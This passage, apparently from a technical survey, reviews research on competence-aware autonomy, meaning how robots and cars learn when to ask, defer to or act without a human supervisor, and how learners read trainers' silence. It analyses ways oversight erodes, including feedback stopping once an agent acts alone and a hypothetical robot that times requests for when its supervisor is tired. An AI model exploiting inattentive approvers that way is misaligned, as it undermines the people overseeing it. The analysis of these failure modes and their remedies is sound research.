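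The proof also requires her reaction probabilities to stay fixed, which is unrealistic for people getting to know a machine. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 college students supervise a simulated robot that took items off grocery shelves, while they also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. On an 11-point scale, they rated their trust in the robot at 7.4 on average after it succeeded and 6.6 after it failed. The researchers fitted a formula for the chance that a student leaves the robot alone with a difficult item:

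1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)).

Engagement, on a scale up to 10, measures how absorbed the student is in the other task. When engagement is 8, the chance of an interruption is 9% if trust is 9 and 21% if trust is 4. At the door, an increase that large would be enough to move the best level from supervised action back to asking. In the fitted model, failures lowered trust and requests for help raised it. So an agent that changes its autonomy level can alter the probabilities it is trying to learn.

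In the journal version, Basich and colleagues reply that reactions should settle once the supervisor knows the system, provided the system's abilities stay the same. They suggest a training phase to speed this up. But a software update can change those abilities at any time. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) proposes moving the affected actions back to a lower level after an update, so that the agent has to collect reactions again. The original model also assumes a single supervisor. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) later describes the model as treating that supervisor as a "stationary black box oracle".

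A less obvious assumption is that each reaction concerns the current action. A driver may brake because of what she expects the car to do next, and the agent will then record an override of an action she didn't object to. Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), proposes an extension to handle such anticipatory reactions.

The system must also keep receiving signals about every action in every situation. Suppose a robot opens 50 doors a day and a certain situation comes up at one door in 10,000. The robot will meet that situation every 200 days on average, so collecting eight approvals will take more than four years. Rare situations are often the dangerous ones, and in some of them even one mistake is unacceptable.

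*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) starts from that problem. Its agent never observes how well an action turned out and can learn only by asking a mentor. The objective is the product of the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them. The paper assumes that what the mentor would do in one case is almost as good in similar ones, so the agent doesn't have to visit every case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work to agents that must also get something done, and guarantees high reward even where some mistakes are irreversible. Both results depend on the assumption about similar cases holding where errors do the most harm, but a theorem that requires repeated visits to every case is of little use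 there.

Finally, the supervisor must permit every level on the way to the lowest-cost one, because the robot explores upward one level at a time. A supervisor might be happy for the robot to open doors while she is elsewhere, but refuse to stand and watch it. Since she rejects the supervised level, the robot never gets to propose the unsupervised one. The condition also fails if she would never allow the lowest-cost level itself, which can easily happen when the model assigns no cost to unsupervised failures, as in the door example.

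### The supervisor sets the target

In this theory, a robot's competence depends on how its supervisor reacts, so it can differ from the robot's ability, which is what the word usually means. A robot might open heavy doors correctly 99 times in 100, but have a supervisor who remembers an older model and refuses five requests in six. Asking then has an expected cost of 10.5, and the robot's competence for heavy doors is to leave them to her. Another robot might dent one door in five while its supervisor reads her email and lets every attempt run. Its competence is at least the supervised level, and she will probably agree if it proposes to work unsupervised. Under the theory, either robot succeeds if it converges to its competence level.

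The authors acknowledge that competence, as they define it, depends on what the supervisor believes, and they defend this as an advantage. A car's sensors may be unable to detect black ice, but the car can still learn that its driver takes over on certain winter mornings, and respect that limit without understanding the reason. This is a good argument when the supervisor knows more than the agent. One part of the journal version explicitly assumes that the supervisor understands the system well enough to prevent any action it can't carry out. The testers who missed most of the dangerous commands in a coding agent's permission prompts would not have satisfied that assumption.

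### What the simulations measured

Basich and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated delivery robot. When it repeated a single task, the robot initially asked its supervisor about 45.8% of its actions and carried out 41.7% unsupervised. By episode 150, it no longer asked, and 87.5% of its actions were unsupervised. The two delivery experiments took about 275 and 375 signals. A simulated driving task took fewer than 60, and the share of states in which the car used the lowest-cost level of autonomy then settled near 90%, presumably because the car never visited the rest. Basich reports that the car was using this level in every state it could reach after about 30 episodes and 50 signals, while the expected cost fell from about 25 to about 10.

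The journal version adds two driving simulations. In one, a car plans routes on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts. At first, the car is allowed to drive unsupervised on clear roads, but not at intersections or obstructions. It receives a penalty of 10 when the supervisor drives, 2 when the supervisor answers a question and 1 when the supervisor watches, plus another 10 for each override. Basich and colleagues programmed four supervisors. Three followed fixed rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise reacted at random. The fourth started at 60% and became more consistent with each trip.

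On a fixed route, the car improved its performance with fewer than 40 signals. On random routes, it reached the optimal level of autonomy in all reachable states with every supervisor, though the one who was 80% consistent had to give about twice as many signals as the more consistent ones. The car also changed its routes to avoid downtown Amherst and the university campus, where pedestrians and blocked views meant it would need more help. Avoiding these places is a legitimate way to save the supervisor's time, but it also means the car gets fewer signals about them.

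The learning car was compared with one that always drove under supervision and never learned. The second car's supervisor had to give signals at a constant rate, while the learning car's supervisor gave fewer over time. This shows that learning reduces the supervisor's burden, but a car that never learns is easy to beat. A simple counting rule, such as requesting unsupervised status after 20 silences in a row, would have been a harder baseline.

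In the other simulation, a car has to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. Asking before each move would take too long, so the car either leaves the manoeuvre to the driver, acts under supervision or acts alone. It reached the optimal level of autonomy in all reachable states after slightly more than 100 overrides. The car's position, the position of oncoming traffic and the right of way make about 50 combinations. With three possible actions, that gives about 150 pairs of situation and action, more than the number of overrides, although the car can't reach all of them. The random forest must have generalised a good deal between cases. This worked because the programmed driver followed a few simple rules based on the same information.

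Software also answered the car's requests for permission. It let the car act alone if the chance of an override was below 15% in the Amherst simulation, or below 5% when passing an obstacle. Under the 5% limit, a car could drive into the oncoming lane by itself even if its driver would have stepped in nearly one time in twenty. A car would need 59 attempts in the same situation without an override to show, at 95% confidence, that the override rate is below 5%.

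The limits may also explain why the less consistent supervisor had to give more signals. At 80% consistency, she reacted at random 20% of the time. Under supervision, half of those random reactions were overrides, so she overrode 10% of acceptable actions. The car needs a lot of data to distinguish that rate from the 15% limit. At 60% consistency, she would override 20% of acceptable actions, and the car would never get permission.

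According to the appendix, the best level for the programmed supervisors in the journal version's driving experiments was always either to leave the action to the person or to do it unsupervised. Asking and supervised action were useful only for learning which of the two applied. The experiments therefore don't show whether the system would learn to keep asking a user who, for example, always wants to see appointments with her director before her assistant enters them.

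All the feedback in the journal version's experiments was simulated, as its appendix states. The only data from real people are overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car. The paper uses these to check which features of a situation were associated with overrides, and the answer differed between the two drivers. Basich says the team deployed and tested an initial version of the system on a working prototype, but gives no measurements of how well it learned from the people in the car.

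### Fewer questions, fewer answers

By the end of the delivery run, 87.5% of the robot's actions could no longer produce a reaction from the supervisor. The system is meant to reach this point, but doing so also cuts off the feedback that justified the robot's autonomy. If a door's hinge became stiff or a new tenant objected to the robot coming in, the supervisor's answers would change, but the robot wouldn't find out because it no longer asks.

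The journal version allows a supervisor who happens to be present to override an unsupervised action. But silence at that level will usually mean that nobody was there. An agent that records those silences will correctly learn that overrides are rare there, but it will have no evidence about whether anyone would have objected. The Amherst simulation sets the chance of such an override to zero.

Learning theorists call this kind of problem *apple tasting*, after an inspector who can identify a bad apple only by tasting it. In the version that *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies, the learner labels each item 1 or 0 and finds out the true label only if it says 1. For an agent, asking corresponds to saying 1 and acting alone to saying 0. The agent will find out that its questions are unnecessary, because the supervisor keeps saying yes, but it won't find out when it acted alone and should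 have asked.

A common remedy is to check some of the cases that seem fine. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this for a program that predicts whether an expert would disagree with a rule of thumb. When the program predicts agreement, it would normally never find out that it was wrong, so it consults the expert on a random sample of those cases. The competence-aware system makes no such checks once it has converged. It stops exploring when further signals seem worthless, which makes sense only if the supervisor's reactions never change.

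The formal rule for gated exploration also can add levels to the profile but not remove them. In *The Digital Apprentice*, an agent needs both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation to move up a level, but the system moves it down automatically when quality declines. This is safer, as long as something still measures quality after the agent has moved up.

Random checks could provide that measurement. If the robot asks before 5% of the doors it would otherwise open alone, the extra questions add only 0.1 to the average cost of a door. The supervisor will see one in twenty of the attempts she would object to, so the first one she sees will be, on average, the twentieth. If such attempts are rare, it takes longer to reach the twentieth, but the average is the same. If she notices only half of the problems she is shown, the average rises to the fortieth. That may be acceptable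 for doors, but checking 5% of attempts is far too few for a car in the oncoming lane.

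## When consistent feedback looks random: missing features and different supervisors

Suppose a delivery robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its planning model records only whether a door is open or closed. Its supervisor approves every request to open a push door and refuses every request to open a pull door. Her answers are correct and consistent, but they look random to the robot. Basich and colleagues use this example to show how a competence-aware system can get stuck at a low autonomy level.

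After 50 approvals and 50 refusals, the robot puts the chance of approval at 50% for every door. The table shows what it would do with and without the missing feature, using the costs from the earlier door example.

| Doors | Approvals | Refusals | Approval rate | Best level so far | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 | 50% | Approved beforehand | 7.5 |
| Push | 50 | 0 | 100% | Supervised | 2.5 |
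| Pull | 0 | 50 | 0% | Done by the person | 10 |

If half of the doors are push doors, telling them apart lowers the average cost from 7.5 to 6.25. The difference is larger if the robot can take a detour at a cost of 6. Without a feature that distinguishes the doors, the robot will avoid them all and get no more answers about them. With the feature, it will go through push doors and detour around pull doors, at an average cost of 4.25.

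### Finding the missing feature

The robot's sensors may well be able to detect how a door opens. Designers leave most such details out of the planning model because each yes-or-no feature can double the number of states, so ten could multiply it by 1,024. In 2020, Basich and colleagues proposed starting with a few features and adding others when the supervisor's reactions show they are needed. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues developed the method further in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (2021). The method uses only reactions the robot already has, so it makes no extra work for the supervisor.

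The robot first looks for situations where it can't predict the reaction to some action, meaning that no signal has an estimated probability above a chosen threshold. The threshold must be lower than the supervisor's own consistency, or her occasional slips would trigger the search. (Both papers print a setting that puts the threshold at 5%. Some signal always exceeds that, so they presumably meant about 95%.)

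A short record can look unpredictable by chance, so the 2020 version required at least 30 observations. The 2021 version calculates how probable the record would be if one signal were correct and the supervisor gave it, say, 95% of the time. If that signal were approval, one refusal in four answers would have a probability of 17%, which is unremarkable, but 50 refusals in 100 would be practically impossible.

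Next, the robot sets aside a quarter of its data and searches the rest for unused features associated with the reactions. For each promising feature, it trains a new feedback profile and tests it on the data it set aside. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. In the example, a profile that includes the door type would score 1. The robot adds the best feature if its profile scores above 0.5 and beats the old profile by at least 0.05.

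Finally, the robot replans, treating push and pull doors as separate situations, and repeats the search if the feedback in any situation is still unpredictable. It doesn't change its model of what its actions do, which Basich and colleagues assume is already accurate wherever the supervisor would let the robot act.

Some features help predict a supervisor's feedback only in combination. If she approves only light doors in one building and only heavy doors in another, neither the door's weight nor the building predicts her answer by itself. The journal version allows the robot to test combinations, but their number grows quickly. Ten unused features form 45 pairs and 120 triples.

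### What the guarantee covers

Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually have no unpredictable situations left if it has access to every feature the supervisor uses, the supervisor is consistent, and the robot keeps getting reactions in every situation.

The first condition fails if, for example, she refuses to let the robot into rooms where she knows a meeting is under way, but the robot can't see the bookings. At best, the robot will learn to rely on something correlated with meetings, such as the time of day. According to the 2020 paper, this can cause problems wherever the correlation doesn't hold.

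Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee can let rare objections go unnoticed. Suppose 3% of the doors are glass and the supervisor refuses all of those but no others. The robot can predict approval with 97% confidence, so it has no reason to look for a missing feature. An override rate of 3% would also fall within the 5% limit for unsupervised action in the stricter of the earlier driving simulations. The robot could then open glass doors unsupervised, although its supervisor has objected every time she saw it try.

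### Campus simulations and a small robot

The method's first tests used a simulated robot that delivered packages on a campus with doors and crosswalks. At the start, the robot's model included only the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The programmed supervisor's feedback also depended on the view at the crosswalk, the size of the door and how it opened. In the 2021 version, the feedback depended on the number of pedestrians too, which the robot couldn't measure, though it had access to the time of day. The researchers also added decoys, such as a building where the colour of every door matched its size.

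Over 200 deliveries between random rooms, the robot in the 2021 version added all four useful features, including the time of day as a stand-in for pedestrians. By the end, it used the lowest-cost autonomy level in about 100% of all states and over 90% of those it visited. A robot without refinement stayed at roughly 93% of all states throughout. It started that high because most states contain no obstacle and the robot could act alone in them. Its supervisor had to keep giving signals at a constant rate, while the refining robot's supervisor gave fewer towards the end.

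The 2020 version shows a clearer gap. On a fixed route, the robot without refinement used the lowest-cost level in fewer than 40% of the states it visited. That was over 40 percentage points below the refining robot, even though the robot without refinement had received over 100 more signals. However, the refining robot never discovered that the view at a crosswalk mattered, because its route included only one crosswalk, where the view was always the same.

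The team also tried the method on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, on a course with push and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help at a pull door. After adding the door type to its model, it went through a push door but then tried another pull door, because it had not yet learned whether the supervisor objected to all pull doors or just the first one. After a refusal there, it switched to a longer route with only push doors. The paper gives no success rates or number of answers for this trial, so the trial shows that the method can run on a real robot but not how reliably.

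The journal version tests refinement with several programmed drivers. One overrides the car in bad weather, another when someone is waiting behind, and a third when the car hesitates too long. When passing an obstacle, the car reached the lowest-cost level in all or nearly all visited states with fewer than 50 signals from each driver. Without refinement, it often settled on leaving the manoeuvre to the driver.

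The weather had no effect on the car's abilities in these simulations, and a driver who feels pressure from the car behind may override the car even when it is waiting safely. The refining car learned to predict such overrides, but they were not evidence that it was driving badly.

### Splitting on a coincidence

A refining agent can also find patterns that aren't there. Suppose a robot has three approvals and three refusals, and the refusals have nothing to do with any feature it records. A feature that is true of half the doors then has a 10% chance of separating the approvals from the refusals perfectly by luck. With 20 such independent features, the chance that at least one does so is 88%. With five approvals and five refusals, that chance falls to 15%.

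Testing on separate data helps if there is enough of it. Suppose the robot sets aside four approvals and four refusals, and an irrelevant feature is true of four of those doors. The feature has only a 1.4% chance of scoring above 0.5. The journal version requires a positive score that beats the old profile by at least 0.2. If the old profile scored 0, the irrelevant feature has a 24% chance of passing. The method also chooses the best feature using the same data, so testing more features makes it more likely that an irrelevant one passes by chance. With ten irrelevant features, the chance that at least one passes is 13% if the score must be above 0.5 and 94% under the journal version's rule.

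More answers don't help if two features always occur together. If every pull door on the robot's route is red and every push door is white, the robot can't tell whether the supervisor objects to pull doors or red ones. It has to come across a red push door or ask about one.

Recent research on robots that learn tasks from people makes more use of such questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies features that its training demonstrations covered poorly and asks for more demonstrations of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that irrelevant features can pick up spurious correlations, and has the robot generate questions about the features it is unsure of. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the person's preference. The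 door robot could similarly ask about two doors that differ only in how they open.

These papers deal with how a robot should do a task, not whether it may act unasked, but the same questions could help with both. Asking them takes up the supervisor's time, which refinement was designed to avoid, but it may be worthwhile. In the door example, a question carries a penalty of 2 and knowing the door type saves an average of 1.25 per door, so the saving from one question that settles the door type outweighs the penalty by the second door.

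Questions about features the robot already knows still don't cover the ones it lacks. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, for teaching a robot new features. To teach the robot to keep away from a laptop, a person gives it a few example movements that start above the laptop and move away. A neural network then learns a feature whose value decreases along each movement.

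### Supervisors who differ

The 50 approvals and 50 refusals could also have come from two supervisors, one who approves everything and one who refuses everything. No feature of the doors would then distinguish the approvals from the refusals. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that influences people's feedback but is missing from an algorithm's training data. When a single model is trained on many people's judgements, for example, the identity of each judge is hidden context, and the model has to combine their preferences into one set.

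The overrides by the two safety drivers in the prototype car show how large such differences can be. Basich and colleagues calculated how strongly each of 11 features correlated with each of three types of override. For one combination of feature and override type, the correlation was −0.55 for one driver and −0.17 for the other. For another, it was 0.26 and −0.15, so the feature went with more overrides by one driver and fewer by the other. According to the text, no correlation was stronger than 0.4, but two in the table are. Even the strongest would account for only about 30% of the variation in that type of override, so most of what the drivers responded to was probably missing from the model.

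One solution, suggested in the 2020 paper, is to learn a separate feedback profile for each supervisor. The contextual model of Mahmud and colleagues also gives each supervisor a state that can change, such as available, busy or tired. It can include shared circumstances too, such as the weather or the number of vehicles that need help. The feedback profile, the penalty the model assigns to using the supervisor's time, and what happens when she takes control all depend on these states. The model also predicts how her state will change, so the agent can plan to reach a difficult spot when the right person is likely to be free.

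Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can reach a destination worth 100 by crossing ice, or one worth 10 by a safe path. An expert can steer it across the ice, but an apprentice would probably let it slide into the water. Each is on duty half the time. The original competence-aware system can't tell them apart, so it estimates that its supervisor fails on ice half the time, and it always takes the safe path. The contextual model crosses the ice only when the expert is on duty, which raises the average reward from 10 to 55, ignoring the penalty for using help.

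In the first experiment, a simulated drone photographs four locations. It can take each picture itself or ask a remote supervisor to take it, and it needs her to confirm that the pictures are good enough. She may be available, partially available or busy, depending on how many other drones need her. The contextual model learned to use the best autonomy level in 100% of states, compared with 78% for the original model.

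The researchers also compared versions that knew the best levels from the start. The contextual model scored lower than the original on the task itself, 213 against 260, but its penalty for using the supervisor's time was 83% smaller. With that penalty subtracted, the contextual model scored 188 and the original scored 116. A simpler model, which knew the supervisor's state and the penalty for using her time but chose only who should be in control, scored 175, so most of the improvement didn't require the full contextual model.

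The second experiment simulated a delivery vehicle with two remote supervisors. One had a reliable connection but was sometimes busy, while the other was always free but its connection could become unstable. The contextual model had the lowest average cost on all eight test routes, between 1% and 19% below the original competence-aware system. When the weather and time of day stayed fixed, both systems learned to use the best level for every action they took, though the original took longer. When these conditions varied, the original sometimes used the best level for only 70% of its actions. It also asked for help about twice as often as the contextual model.

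These results depend on the agent always knowing the supervisor's state. A dispatch system can report that she is on another call or has a poor connection, but it can't easily detect whether she is tired or distracted. Mahmud and colleagues leave hidden states to future work. They prove that the contextual model converges under the same conditions as the original, but the contextual model has more to learn. If there are five supervisors and each can be in three states, there are 243 joint states, and the proof requires the agent to keep getting reactions in all of them.

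### Supervisors who change

A supervisor may also change gradually, which can mislead a refining agent. Suppose she refuses every request to open a door during her first winter with the robot, then comes to trust it and approves every request from spring onwards. All her refusals came in winter, and all her approvals came later, so the robot may conclude that she objects to it opening doors in winter. If so, it will go back to leaving doors for her to open the following December.

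Familiarity can also make a supervisor less careful. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites research showing that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. If a supervisor approves requests without really checking them, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest.

Knowing the supervisor's state could even make this worse. Suppose she refuses pull doors when alert but approves everything when tired. With the earlier costs, asking about a pull door costs 12 when she is alert and 3 when she is tired, while leaving the door to her costs 10. If waiting costs less than 7, the robot's lowest-cost plan is to wait until she is tired and then ask. The contextual model rules this out only if its domain model predicts that the robot will fail to open the door.

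*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends checking how quickly people approve requests and how often they edit or reject them. It also recommends mixing in proposals with deliberate serious errors, and blocking these planted proposals before they take effect. If a supervisor approves most of the planted errors she sees late in the day, the agent should disregard her late approvals instead of saving its requests for the evening.

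## Experiments on what trainers mean by silence

Supervisors also differ in when they react. Silence is a bad sign from a supervisor who praises good work and lets mistakes pass, but a good sign from one who speaks up only when something goes wrong. Friday treated silence from either as permission to act once its time limit had run out. In the 2010s, several research groups had people train simple learners, recorded when the trainers stayed silent, and tested what a learner could conclude from the silence.

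### Training a dog to chase rats

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog to guard a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. If it ran in the correct direction, the rat fled. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and decided when to end the session. The dog did not know which points were next to each other, so it had to learn the correct direction for each one separately. Unlike an override, a punishment didn't stop the action under way and only affected what the dog did next time.

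The researchers sorted the sessions by whether the trainer reacted to more than half of the dog's right actions and to more than half of its wrong ones. They also ran the experiment with paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

| Trainer usually reacts to | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong actions | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
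| Right actions only | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Wrong actions only | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Neither | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The two groups differ so much partly because of recruitment. Many volunteers came from dog-training forums, including a Facebook group about positive reinforcement, and in the first volunteer study the more experienced dog trainers were more likely to reward without punishing. The paid workers earned a bonus if their learner reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to react as often as possible. Some workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but this made no significant difference. In later runs, the dog cried out when punished. Trainers gave mostly rewards in 24% of those sessions, compared with 10 to 14% when the dog made no sound, but this difference wasn't significant either.

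So the share of people with each habit in one group is a poor guide to the share in another. A learner has to find out which habits its own trainer has.

### How silence enters the calculation

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action she thinks is right, and with probability μ⁻ after one she thinks is wrong. The chance of silence is then

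after a right action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and withholds 80% of her intended praise but only 10% of her intended criticism. She is silent after 76.5% of right actions and 13.5% of wrong ones, so her silence is 5.7 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. If another trainer withholds 10% of her praise and 80% of her criticism, her silence is 5.7 times as likely after a wrong action. If a trainer withholds praise and criticism at the same rate, her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about the action.

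A reward has a ratio of (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 in this example, whatever the trainer's habits. Trainers gave the wrong reaction about 8.5% of the time in the volunteer studies, which makes the ratio about 11, and 3.4% of the time in one of the paid studies, which makes it about 28. Some trainers said they had mistimed their reactions or hit the wrong buttons.

Silence can be informative even from a trainer in the top row of the table. A trainer who reacts to 95% of the actions she thinks are right and 55% of those she thinks are wrong counts as reacting to both. If she misjudges 5% of actions, she is still about six times as likely to be silent after a wrong action as after a right one.

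The first algorithm to use this model was Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), which Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). For each of the 12 points, SABL stores the probability that each direction is correct, starting at 25%. After each run, it multiplies every direction's probability by how likely the trainer's reaction would be if that direction were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. It always chooses the most probable direction.

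Suppose the dog runs left for the first time and the trainer does nothing. If she is the trainer who usually withholds praise, the probability that left is correct rises from 25% to 65%. If she is the one who usually withholds criticism, that probability falls to 5.6%, and the probability of each other direction rises to about 31%.

SABL needs to know μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. An extension, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them during training. If rewards have already shown that left is correct for one point, the learner can check how the trainer responded when the learner ran in other directions there. If she did nothing, she probably doesn't punish mistakes, so her silence elsewhere suggests that the action was wrong.

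For each point, I-SABL picks the direction with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences,

where it counts only the reactions to that direction at that point. The weights are

α = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] × ∬ *p*(*h* | μ⁺, μ⁻, *g*) dμ⁺ dμ⁻

β = ∬ *p*(*h* | μ⁺, μ⁻, *g*) × ln{[(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻] / [εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻]} dμ⁺ dμ⁻.

Here *h* is the history of the session and *g* is the current guess at the correct directions. The logarithms are of the likelihood ratios for a reward and for silence. The integrals run over all values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ from 0 to 1, giving more weight to pairs that fit the history. I-SABL calculates the weights, updates its guess, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

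At the start of the session, β is 0 because every pair of habits is matched by its opposite. Once the history makes it certain which trainer is present, a silence counts as 0.59 of a reward if she is the one who withholds praise, and as 0.59 of a punishment if she is the opposite trainer.

### What the algorithms gained

In the first volunteer study, 126 people signed up and 71 finished at least one session. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two methods that turn a reward into +1 and a punishment into −1, then choose the direction with the highest average. One ignores silence and the other counts it as 0. SABL learned all 12 directions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the method that ignores silence and 19% for the one that counts it as 0.

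SABL did better because it treated reactions as evidence about which direction was correct, and perhaps also because it used only the last reaction to each run, which let trainers correct a mistake. Silence didn't contribute to this advantage, because the researchers had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value, which makes SABL ignore silence.

*Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) points out that if silence counts as 0, a learner can't tell whether to settle for a 0, which is better than −1, or look for a +1. Silences also pull a direction's average toward 0. One reward followed by nine silences gives an average of 0.1, and a single mistaken punishment then lowers it to 0, the same as for directions the dog has never tried.

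The second study did test the value of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignores it. The study recruited mostly people with dog-training experience, and 26 of the 43 who signed up finished a session. I-SABL learned all 12 directions in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Both got half or three-quarters of the directions right about equally fast. I-SABL did better only later, once it had seen enough explicit reactions to infer the trainer's habits. The gain would probably have been smaller with the paid workers, who reacted to nearly everything.

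Researchers can use simulated trainers to measure how much a wrong assumption harms learning. In one test, a learner on a 15-by-15 grid had to identify which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. The table shows the average number of steps this took. "Failed" means the learner didn't succeed in most runs.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL ignoring silence | SABL taking silence as bad | SABL taking silence as good |
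|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Failed | 51 |

When the trainer mostly gave only approval or only disapproval, an agent that ignored silence took two to four times as many steps to learn as one that read it correctly, and an agent that read it backwards usually failed to learn. An agent that doesn't know its supervisor's habits should therefore ignore her silence until it has learned them from her explicit reactions, which is roughly what I-SABL does. These figures are a best case for I-SABL, since the simulated trainers followed the same formulas that it uses.

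All these trainers were teaching a learner what to do, not whether it could act without asking.

### A trainer who may not be watching

In the dog experiments, trainers had little to do except watch the screen. The supervisor of an office assistant has other work. If she is watching a fraction *w* of the time, and the agent can't tell when, the likelihood ratio of her silence becomes

[1 − *w* + *w* × *P*(silence after right)] ÷ [1 − *w* + *w* × *P*(silence after wrong)].

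The table applies this to the two trainers from the earlier example.

| Time spent watching | Silence, praise mostly held back | Silence, criticism mostly held back | Reward from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7 | 0.18 | 19 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 19 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.94 | 19 |

Inattention moves the value of silence towards 1 for both trainers, so knowing their habits helps very little. Inattention also makes explicit reactions rarer, but it doesn't weaken them as long as the trainer makes no more mistakes than before.

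A run of silences is even weaker evidence than these ratios suggest, because people leave and return for long stretches. Suppose the trainer who holds back most of her praise watches a tenth of the time, but is either present or absent for all ten repetitions of an action, and stays silent throughout. The combined ratio is 1.008, not the roughly 1.9 that comes from multiplying ten ratios of 1.07. If she had been there, she would probably have reacted at least once, so the long silence is mainly evidence that she was away.

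An agent can avoid this mistake if it can detect attention. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) notes that a robot in long-term use is unlikely to be supervised continuously. In the resulting method, as Sarraf (2024) describes it, the robot keeps to actions the person has already praised while she isn't paying attention. It can therefore try new things only when somebody is there to object. The follow-up by Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, lets the robot ask a busy teacher for her attention, which it does mainly in situations it knows little about.

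### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer could also tell supervisors how the agent will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this with 26 volunteers in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets while avoiding a ghost, and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. On average, they were silent 30% of the time.

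At first, the instructions didn't mention silence. The researchers then told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same moves again in mirrored videos, which looked like new games.

A learning program then played 1,000 games with each set of judgements to guide it. For each move, it calculated the probability that the move was good as

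*C*^Δ ÷ [*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ],

where Δ is the number of "correct" judgements minus the number of "bad" ones. *C* is the assumed chance that a judgement is accurate, which the researchers set to 70%. The program combined this probability with what it was learning from its own scores.

With the original instructions, the program's average score was 462 on one board and 413 on the other, compared with 426 and 354 without a teacher. Telling people that silence would count against Pac-Man made almost no difference (459 and 410). Telling them that it would count in Pac-Man's favour lowered the scores to 447 and 371. These volunteers were told to press "correct" only when they were sure a move was the best one, so they may have given less explicit guidance about moves that were good but not the best.

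Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the program interpreted silence. Counting it as "correct" worked best on both boards, even with the volunteers who had heard that silence would mean the opposite. (The survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, reports instead that the learner had to adjust its interpretation to the instructions.)

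This could mean that people naturally use silence as approval, but the paper gives another possible reason. The videos showed mostly good play, and labelling every move in them "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". If 90% of moves are good, and silence is three times as likely after a bad move as after a good one, a silence lowers the odds that the move was good from 9:1 to 3:1. A program that counts every silence as approval will then be right about 75% of the silences, even though each one is evidence against the move. For a riskier kind of move that is good only half the time, it will be right about 25%. Treating silence as approval can therefore work for an agent that mostly does well, until it tries something difficult.

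### Praise that fades

The discussion so far has assumed that a trainer's habits stay fixed. In the first volunteer study, the trainer kept the same habit in both halves of the session 85% of the time. But a session of 100 rats takes little more than three minutes, and some trainers changed their habits even in that time. One rewarded every correct run at first and only some later, while ignoring mistakes throughout.

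MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether reactions depend on how well the learner is already doing. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest path that avoided green squares, rating each step from −50 to 50. In its first two walks, the dog either crossed the green squares, took an unnecessary detour around them, or took the best path. In the third walk, every dog took the detour. On average, workers praised the first step of that walk when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punished it otherwise. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best path.

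MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner would usually do:

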